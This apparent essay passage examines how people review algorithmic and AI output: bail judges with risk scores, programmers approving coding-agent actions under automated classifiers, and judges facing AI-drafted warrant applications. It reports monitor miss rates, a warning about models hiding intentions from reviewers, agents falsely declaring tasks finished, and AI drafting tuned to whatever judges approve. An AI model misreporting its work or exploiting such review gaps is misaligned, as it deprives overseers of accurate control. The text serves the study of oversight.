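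Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, and seemed to pay attention to more useful facts, such as a violent charge involving an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The study included only 62 judges, so the best group was tiny and the details of what set it apart are uncertain.

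Private information therefore explains some overrides, but probably not most. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where the researchers could see everything the judge saw, including the police affidavits. Such data should make it easier to tell useful private knowledge from noise.

### The blame for releasing someone

Albright's own explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. A judge is much more likely to be blamed for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime than for jailing one who would have behaved well, because everyone can see the first mistake and nobody can ever prove the second.

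The argument can be written as a comparison of expected costs. A judge sets lenient bail when

P(offence if released) × blame for the offence < P(jail if bail is set) × cost of jailing

Suppose a judge counts the blame for a release that goes wrong as 10 and the burden on her of jailing someone as 2, and half of the people she sets money bail for can't pay it. The expected burden of setting bail is then 1, so she releases people whose risk is below 10%. If the state recommends release, she can say she followed the rules when something goes wrong. If that halves the blame to 5, she will release people with a risk of up to 20% without having learned anything new about them.

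After Kentucky's law took effect, lenient bail rose across the whole low and moderate risk range, even though judges already knew the risk levels. The theory that recommendations shield judges from blame predicts this rise. If recommendations only conveyed information, the law should have had little effect. Albright also cites reports that judges in New York City routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to.

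The Kentucky result doesn't prove that judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame. A judge might follow a new law because she respects the legislature, or because disagreeing now required a brief explanation. The recommendation also came from a statute, so it isn't clear that software not backed by a law would protect a judge from blame in the same way.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. The judges agreed with the algorithm more often when a visible mistake would have hurt them most, though they might have become harsher before an election without it.

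Much of the evidence that judges act independently of risk scores comes from recommendations to be lenient. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges who followed the recommendation risked a headline about an offender they had released. When the recommendation is jail, the judge who overrides it takes that risk. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal after a man given low bail killed someone, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment.

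Distrust and professional pride should lead judges to override a recommendation to detain about as readily as one to release. Private information could also lead a judge to override a recommendation to detain, but she would need more confidence in it because she would be contradicting a written warning. Fear of blame, which encourages judges to override recommendations to release, would discourage them from overriding recommendations to detain. How much less often they would override these depends on how much each motive contributes, which nobody has measured. Courts could learn a good deal by publishing separate override rates for the two kinds of recommendation.

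Public opinion may not push judges to check risk scores carefully either. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) found that people considered decisions by a machine alone less fair than decisions by a human. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even if the human hardly scrutinised it.

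### Judges with language models

Language models can produce both a score and legal reasoning. In *Judge AI* (2026), Eric Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students' had, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up based on another experiment, found no invented material or logical errors in the model's legal reasoning.

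These results suggest that a model can be more consistent than judges on a tidy written problem. They don't show whether a judge would decide better with the model's help, or notice when the model was wrong.

The largest experiment on judges who use a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, 180 judges got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. JudgeGPT searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and linked its answers to the passages it had used.

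The researchers estimate that a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, when about a fifth of its judges had the tool and the training. Appeals per resolved case did not increase, but higher courts may take years to reverse a bad ruling, so it is too early to know whether the decisions were as sound.

The size of the gain is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved about 30% more cases, or about 35 a month on top of the usual 115. Yet trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five messages a week over the first 40 weeks. They may have used other chatbots too, or learned something from the course that helped them with every case. The estimate comes from comparing districts over time, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomised judges would be.

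In nearly 60% of their messages to JudgeGPT, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked it to write or edit something after they had apparently made up their minds. In another fifth, they left more of the substance to JudgeGPT, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an opinion without giving much guidance. Training led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely.

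The quality of written rulings showed no clear decline. A language model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the experiment, and rated the later one better 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% for the group without JudgeGPT. Its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other, which reduces the concern that a model might be biased towards prose polished by another model. The study included no deliberately wrong answers, so it can't show how often judges would have accepted them.

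There is less evidence on time saved. The Pakistani judges who got the tool reported no significant change in hours spent on legal research. In *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says that AI instantly produces a timeline that would take his clerks between 30 minutes and an hour. His estimate doesn't include the time it takes to check the timeline against the filings. PYMNTS reports that 38% of 112 federal judges in a survey had never used AI in their work, and that two judges admitted that their staff had used it to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors.

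### A draft compared with a number

A risk score gives a judge one fact about a case, and she still has to decide what to do and explain why. A draft ruling already contains a selection of facts, a legal argument and an order. As with a drafted prescription, signing it takes less work than rejecting it. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by saying only two words on the phone, so their high override rate is weak evidence of how often judges would rewrite a draft.

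Overrides are also harder to count. A judge who corrects three sentences in a draft ruling but keeps its conclusion has partly disagreed with it. She may feel that she has reviewed the whole ruling when she has only improved its style.

A careful reader can check a draft more thoroughly than a score of "moderate", because the draft includes reasons and citations. But good prose can also hide weak reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. With access to legal sources, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the test questions correctly, but the models' written rulings averaged below 40% for accurate legal reasoning. The judges who marked them noted that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

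A draft may also influence a judge before she has formed a view. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in judges. They also describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Tom Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues plausibly, but without testing the claim, that an AI draft is an especially strong anchor because it looks just like a lawyer's work.

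No published experiment seems to have measured how strongly AI drafts anchor judges. A good experiment would give judges the same case files with no draft, a sound draft or a draft with a planted error, and compare their rulings and the time they took. Chinese courts could supply the material, since Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) report that they already use software to generate draft judgments in certain contexts.

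## Programmers approving the actions of AI agents

Many programmers use coding agents, which are language models that carry out software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Agents often stop to ask for permission, and a busy programmer may already answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, much as a judge would work through a stack of AI drafts.

### Permission during the work, review afterwards

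Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, can read and search her files without asking. Under its original default setting, it shows her each file change or command before carrying it out and waits for her to allow or refuse it. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands. By default, it asks for approval only when it needs something outside the sandbox, such as internet access.

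The finished code then usually goes to a colleague as a pull request, a page that shows which lines have changed. The colleague can comment, ask for corrections or approve the change, which joins the shared code only after approval. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), this became standard practice in the 2000s and 2010s, when reviews generally took between a few hours and a day.

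Reviewing the finished code can't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

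These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found similar results among 107 practitioners: 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

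### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them too.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude writes before starting work, so they don't accept everything it proposes. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and it arrives before the programmer starts waiting for a result. But plans may also need correcting more often than single commands, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a small change.

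Anthropic also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who met the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

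This is rare direct evidence that people detect less as approvals pile up. It doesn't show whether the testers were tired or had learned to expect harmless requests, because someone who reaches the fiftieth request has seen 49 harmless ones. Faster clickers may also have been more likely to get that far, unless the vendor chose the moment at random. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own files would probably do better than 13.6%, but dangerous commands in real work are often less obvious.

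### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Programmers can also let the agent run without asking for approval and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.

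These trends are compatible because a programmer who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing the next one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she lets it run, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching, but acknowledges that they may be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

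Interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm. Interrupting is also too late once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers are irreversible, but an agent that takes thousands of actions for a programmer could still take several irreversible ones.

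### What the request shows

Some dangerous requests look harmless even to an attentive reader. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later requests approval to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoices.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 per version, each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

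| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

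Giving reviewers more information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but about doubled the time per decision. For 100 requests a day, that means 55 minutes of reading instead of 27. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of unsafe requests in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

Most commercial agents show much less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common kind of request, a raw command on a single line, is also the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't made the command's effect clear,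 with some reports involving both. People don't report uneventful sessions, so these numbers can't show how often approval fails.

### Twice the output at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise.

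The number of people reviewing code grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

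For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people commented on 39 and left 61 without a comment. By the end, that 100 had grown to 310, of which people commented on about 65 and left about 245 without a comment. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of pull requests she approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and approved most of the extra work without comment. However, a reviewer can read work carefully and still approve it without comment. The AI reviewers may also have already pointed out the obvious problems, leaving people with less to say.

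The steady revert rate suggests that sudden, obvious failures did not become more common. But programmers revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is better than repairing it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does clumsy code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. Once colleagues have built on a faulty change, they will usually patch it instead of reverting it. Problems in the code from early 2026 also had little time to appear before the study ended.

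He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

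### Review depth and defects elsewhere

Human review has also become sparser in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on changes without it. The share of changes without traceable AI use that got any human review stayed at about 80%.

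Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code as before, so people may have written roughly the same total number of comments, spread over more lines. That fits what happened at He's company, where the number of commented reviews stayed flat. Comments per line would also fall if AI used more lines to do the same job.

The evidence on review time conflicts. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, changes written with AI closed faster and mostly without an explicit review. The company's comparison is fairer because it holds the author constant, but the results may also differ because the open-source projects have different habits.

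Few of these studies count defects directly. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, and 41% said agents often declared a task finished when parts were missing or broken. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which developers later rewrote more of the code that agents had produced, but also an experiment in which AI-assisted code was no harder for other developers to maintain. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers with AI help find more minor problems but no more serious ones. If the same is true of the newest AI reviewers, a company that reviews 84% of its changes with AI may be less protected than it appears.

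### Asking less often

AI companies have responded by interrupting people less and saving their attention for risky steps, much as some hospitals did when they ranked their drug warnings. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which sends Codex's requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex still needs approval for the same actions as before. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 in its sandbox without needing approval, and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

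Anthropic's similar system, auto mode, became the default on most Claude Code plans in August. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A classifier judges riskier actions, such as running commands, from the user's request and the proposed action. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick first check stops anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders what the first stopped. The second check cuts wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user for approval.

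In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from fewer interruptions, but small choices in the study's design can't explain a gap as large as that between the testers' 14% and auto mode's 89%.

A third approach is to let users write their own rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less of this overreach than having the user approve each action or having an AI review it. Most people had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make the decisions, and they approved most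 of the overreach.

### Letting a machine judge the risk

Under auto mode or Auto-review, an automated checker decides which actions are risky enough for a person to see. If it wrongly lets a risky action through, the programmer never gets the chance to refuse it. A checker built by the same company as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

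Whether auto mode is a loss depends on how carefully the programmer checked approval requests before. Anthropic says it is a substantial improvement for people who had turned the requests off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The classifier's mistakes suggest that human approval is still most useful for confirming what the user has agreed to. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions, and it missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) may not want the agent to overwrite its history, and could quickly say so if asked. The experiment with paid testers couldn't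 measure this advantage, because the testers had no projects or intentions of their own. The 52 actions also came from sessions where someone had noticed a problem, so they exclude dangerous actions that both the employee and later checks had missed.

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Bodkin and colleagues object to accepting AI review as a substitute for people understanding what they build. Under their proposal, which no company has tried yet, independent auditors would pick a sample of projects at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could explain a project, work on it would stop until someone could. If a quarter of all projects would fail this test, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one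 of them. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits.

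## What the cases predict for judges asked to approve AI-generated state actions

A police force or benefits agency could use an AI system to draft applications to search a home or stop a payment and send them to a judge, much as a coding agent requests a programmer's approval before running a risky command. No court seems to handle such applications in bulk yet, so predictions have to come from similar cases.

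### How the cases compare

| Reviewers | Who proposes | Time per item | Share flawed | Independent information | Feedback on errors | Cost of refusing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a simulator | Automated aid | 10 seconds | 12% | Gauges that were always right | Unknown | None | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Swedish radiologists | AI risk score | About a minute | Under 1% had cancer | The image | Tests after each recall | Perhaps a missed cancer | Found 29% more cancers |
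| Doctors | Prescribing software | Seconds | Varied by hospital | Patient's record | Unknown | Often one click | Overrode 46–96% of warnings |
| Polish counsellors | Profiling software | 4–7 minutes | Unknown | Interview | No appeals | Written reason, managers' scrutiny | Changed 0.58% of profiles |
| Patent examiners | Inventor | 19 hours | Unknown | Their own search | Unknown | Written argument | Approved more as their hours fell |
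| Kentucky bail judges | Risk score and state law | A few minutes | Unknown | Court officer's call | Only on people released | Two spoken words | Rejected half of lenient recommendations |
| Programmers | AI agent | Under a minute | Probably low | Code and files | When something breaks | Delay | Approved 97% of requests |
| Utah judges | Police officer | 3 minutes | Unknown | Almost none | Rare | Written explanation | Approved 98% in the end |
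| British commissioners | Agency and minister | Up to 45 minutes | Unknown | Can question the agency | Inspections | Written reasons | Approved 99.8% |

Most of these people did whatever took the least work or exposed them to the least blame. Doctors dismissed warnings, and Polish counsellors accepted profiles. Kentucky judges avoided blame by overriding recommendations to release people, which took two words.

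The Swedish radiologists did best. They could compare the software's score with the image, and they soon learned from tests whether a suspicion had been right. But a judge reviewing an AI-drafted warrant application would see only what the system included, and she would rarely hear about a search that found nothing.

The rows differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show which difference matters most. British commissioners, for example, have perhaps 15 times as long as Utah judges and refuse even less often, but ministers and officials may have removed the weak requests first. The patent examiners' promotions are still the best evidence of how time affects refusals.

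### How AI already enters applications

Police already use AI to write incident reports. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts a report from a camera's audio. Fortune (2024) reported that an AI tool took eight seconds to write a report on an Oklahoma City sergeant's search for suspects. Such a report normally took him 30 to 45 minutes. A small but growing number of departments in Michigan use AI for reports, according to ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

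These reports often supply the facts for a judge's decision, although they aren't warrant applications. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) argues that they influence findings of probable cause, detention before trial and plea bargains, especially in minor cases that nobody investigates much further. Some drafts also go beyond describing events. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* reports that a sheriff's office used Draft One partly to summarise a discussion of a case's legal implications.

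Officers are supposed to correct AI-drafted reports before anyone relies on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports. The researchers had added invented facts, left things out and put events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and weren't working on real cases, so they might do better on the job. But a judge who wasn't at the scene has even less chance of noticing such an error in a report the officer has already approved.

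Sometimes a court can compare a report with a recording. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis, found that immigration agents' accounts of using force didn't match their body-camera footage. One agent had given ChatGPT a short description and several images and asked it to write the narrative, which Ellis thought might explain the inaccuracies (Lauer, 2025, *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'*). Ellis had the footage because people had sued, but a judge reviewing a warrant application usually has only the application.

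Other tools analyze the evidence itself. Longeye, which 35 American law enforcement agencies are trying out, searches recordings and documents and links each finding to its source. An Oklahoma City detective told The Indiana Lawyer that it cut the time she spends monitoring jail calls from about 20 hours a week to under five (*Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*). At least a dozen agencies use a similar product called TimePilot, according to The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence*.

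Judges may not learn that AI was involved. Utah and California require police to disclose when generative AI helped write a report, but those laws may not cover a tool that only analyses evidence. Criminal Legal News gives the example of software that "enhances" a blurred number plate by inventing detail. Police trace the car's owner from the invented number, and their report refers only to a review of the footage and further investigation.

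In November 2026, an Arizona court commissioner released a drunk-driving suspect because of a notice at the end of the police report that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to write it. A state trooper had arrested the man for driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour, and reported a smell of alcohol and open containers in the car. The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations and found that he couldn't determine probable cause, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Prosecutors could still pursue the case. The man then missed his next court date, according to Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026).

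Fenzel's decision is good evidence that a judge can resist an AI draft, but he was responding to the notice and hadn't found a mistake. If every report carried the same notice, courts could hardly release everyone, and judges might soon stop noticing it, as doctors do with repeated drug warnings. Officers might also leave the notice out where the law allows. Later that month, the county attorney's office emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

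The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* introduces a reference card to help judges assess the reliability, sufficiency and source of digital and AI evidence when they have to decide quickly. Asking where a fact came from is sensible but takes time, so a judge with only three minutes may not do it.

In all these examples a police officer still decides whether to apply. An AI system that chose whom to search as well as how to describe the evidence would remove one of the people who might have stopped a bad application.

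### The closest experiment

No published study seems to have measured how well judges review actions proposed by an AI system. The closest study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), tested AI as a checker of legal paperwork. A court enters a default judgment for the side that sued when the other side doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, people sued over debts respond in only 6% of cases, so the court usually hears only one side, as it does when it considers a warrant application.

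The court's staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, six had defects that serious, but the court had refused none on the grounds the researchers audited. A legal audit can therefore measure the share of flawed requests, which the Utah warrant study couldn't do.

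The researchers then built an assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passage it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took about a quarter less time. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 for students without it. Of 11 defects that should have prevented judgment, students with the assistant caught nine and those without it caught eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

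Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but the assistant's benefits outweighed those losses.

These results are encouraging, but they came from a single four-hour session in which students had a checklist and more time than court staff get, and nobody reviewed 50 cases in a row. The assistant was checking papers that creditors had filed to win money, not the output of another AI system.

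### Hours needed and hours available

Utah's records give a rough idea of how many applications a court can handle. In January 2020 its judges received an average of 42.2 warrant applications a day and spent a median of about three minutes on each. The table multiplies that volume by ten and by a hundred, and also shows the hours needed if judges spent ten minutes on each.

| Applications a day | Judge-hours at 3 minutes | Judge-hours at 10 minutes |
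|---|---|---|
| 42.2 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 422 | 21 | 70 |
| 4,220 | 211 | 703 |

Utah has eight judicial districts, each typically with one judge on call. If those judges spent eight hours a day only reviewing applications, they would have 64 hours a day between them. That is enough time for ten times the current volume at three minutes per application, but not at ten minutes. At a hundred times the current volume, they would have 55 seconds per application, about as long as the fastest tenth of approvals take now.

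These estimates are probably too optimistic. Total time depends on the average review time, which de Figueiredo and colleagues put at about nine minutes, although files left open inflate that figure. The work is also unevenly distributed. Salt Lake City's district received about 15 applications a day. At ten times that volume, its on-call judge would spend seven and a half hours a day on reviews of three minutes each, on top of other duties.

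A tenfold rise may never happen. Utah's warrant applications grew by 16–17% a year from 2017 to 2020, and at that rate it would take about 15 years. AI could speed this up by writing the applications, but the evidence that it saves police time is mixed. Companies that sell report-writing tools claim savings of 80–90%, while the most rigorous study cited in the Federation of American Scientists' memo found none. Police also have to carry out the searches, and they can search only so many houses in a day. An AI system could read thousands of phone or email accounts, so requests for digital records would probably grow fastest.

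AI products are also creating new records for investigators to request. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify an unknown ChatGPT user from the wording of his prompts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

Programmers have dealt with similar growth partly by letting software test the code. Courts have less scope for this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a computer can check much of an AI agent's programming automatically, but a qualified person has to assess its legal work.

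### The same mistake in many applications

People make many kinds of mistakes, but one AI system may repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose police officers write 1,000 warrant applications, and 50 contain unrelated flaws. An AI system also writes 1,000, and 50 treat a phone's approximate location as proof that its owner was inside a particular house. If judges have a 10% chance of noticing each flaw, they will catch about five in either group.

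The repeated flaw may then be easier to deal with. If judges have an independent 10% chance of noticing it in each of the 50 flawed AI applications, the chance that they notice it at least once is 99.5%. The developers can correct the system once, which is easier than correcting 50 unrelated habits, and the police can search its earlier applications for the same mistake.

But the chances may not be separate. Judges have similar training and would read the same persuasive wording, so if one of them accepts the inference about the phone, the others probably will too. If judges always recognise one kind of flaw in ten and never recognise the other nine, they still catch 10% of flawed applications on average. But a flaw repeated in 50 applications then has a 90% chance of getting through in all 50, which is much higher than if the chances were separate.

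Familiar wording makes judges more likely to miss a flaw that is repeated across affidavits. One judge in Utah skips to the new part of near-identical affidavits, and a judge who does this would skip the part that contains the repeated flaw.

Benefits agencies have already made mistakes of this kind, in Michigan's fraud findings and Australia's Robodebt scheme, by averaging people's earnings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Robodebt as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm.

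Refusing a flawed application may not remove the flaw. In Utah, officers eventually got approval for about seven in ten of the applications that failed at first. An AI system could rewrite a refused application within seconds, and developers who trained it on judges' decisions might teach it to write whatever gets approved. If so, a growing share of its flaws would be ones judges don't notice.

### Four predictions

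The following predictions assume that an AI system drafts most warrant applications in a state like Utah, that the number of applications rises tenfold within two years, and that the court keeps the same rules and number of judges on call. The percentages are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The median review takes less than three minutes | 80% |
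| After two years, judges refuse a smaller share of first applications than before | 70% |
| Judges miss more than half of the drafts that subtly contradict the attached evidence | 80% |
| If urgent requests get faster decisions and nobody audits the label, the urgent share at least doubles | 65% |

The prediction about review time rests mostly on arithmetic, since judges would need 19 more hours a day to keep spending as long on each application as they do now. Confidence isn't higher because judges could work longer or let applications wait. AI systems may also write longer applications, which Utah judges take somewhat longer to review.

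Refusals should fall, because explaining a refusal takes time. Patent examiners approved more applications when they had less time. Some of the fall would be harmless, since software would presumably leave out fewer addresses and signatures than tired officers do. Refusals could rise at first, as more judges react like Fenzel. Disability judges also approved slightly fewer claims when colleagues retired and their own workload grew. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study suggesting that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, in which a run of approvals makes a refusal seem due. That might keep the refusal rate from falling to zero, but it wouldn't help judges refuse the right applications.

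The most direct evidence concerns subtle errors. Most paid testers approved a coding agent's plainly dangerous command, and subtle flaws are harder to spot, though judges have more training and more at stake than the testers did. Volunteers did much better when they could see an action's overall effect, but half of their requests were unsafe, and judges looking for rare flaws would probably do worse. If a fact is missing from both the application and the attached papers, judges will almost never notice, whatever the volume.

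The prediction about urgency relies mainly on British requests for communications data, where use of the urgent label grew until the regulator objected. A court that checks how the label is used could probably prevent much of that growth. An AI system might also apply the label more consistently than hurried detectives do, unless its users ask it to get decisions quickly.

### Reasons to expect better

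Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often ignored risk scores, but this is weak evidence that judges would resist AI-written search applications. The judges who ignored the scores were mostly rejecting advice to be lenient, whereas refusing a search takes more explaining and exposes a judge to blame if the suspect later hurts someone.

AI drafts could also be better documented than human ones. A good system could link every factual statement to a recording or document, as Longeye does, so that a judge could check a doubtful sentence in seconds. Links would probably reduce the kind of unsupported statements that inspectors found in the FBI's surveillance applications, which is the strongest reason to prefer AI drafts. But a judge can't tell from the links what the system left out. Links may also reassure judges who never open them, so courts would need to record whether judges follow the links.

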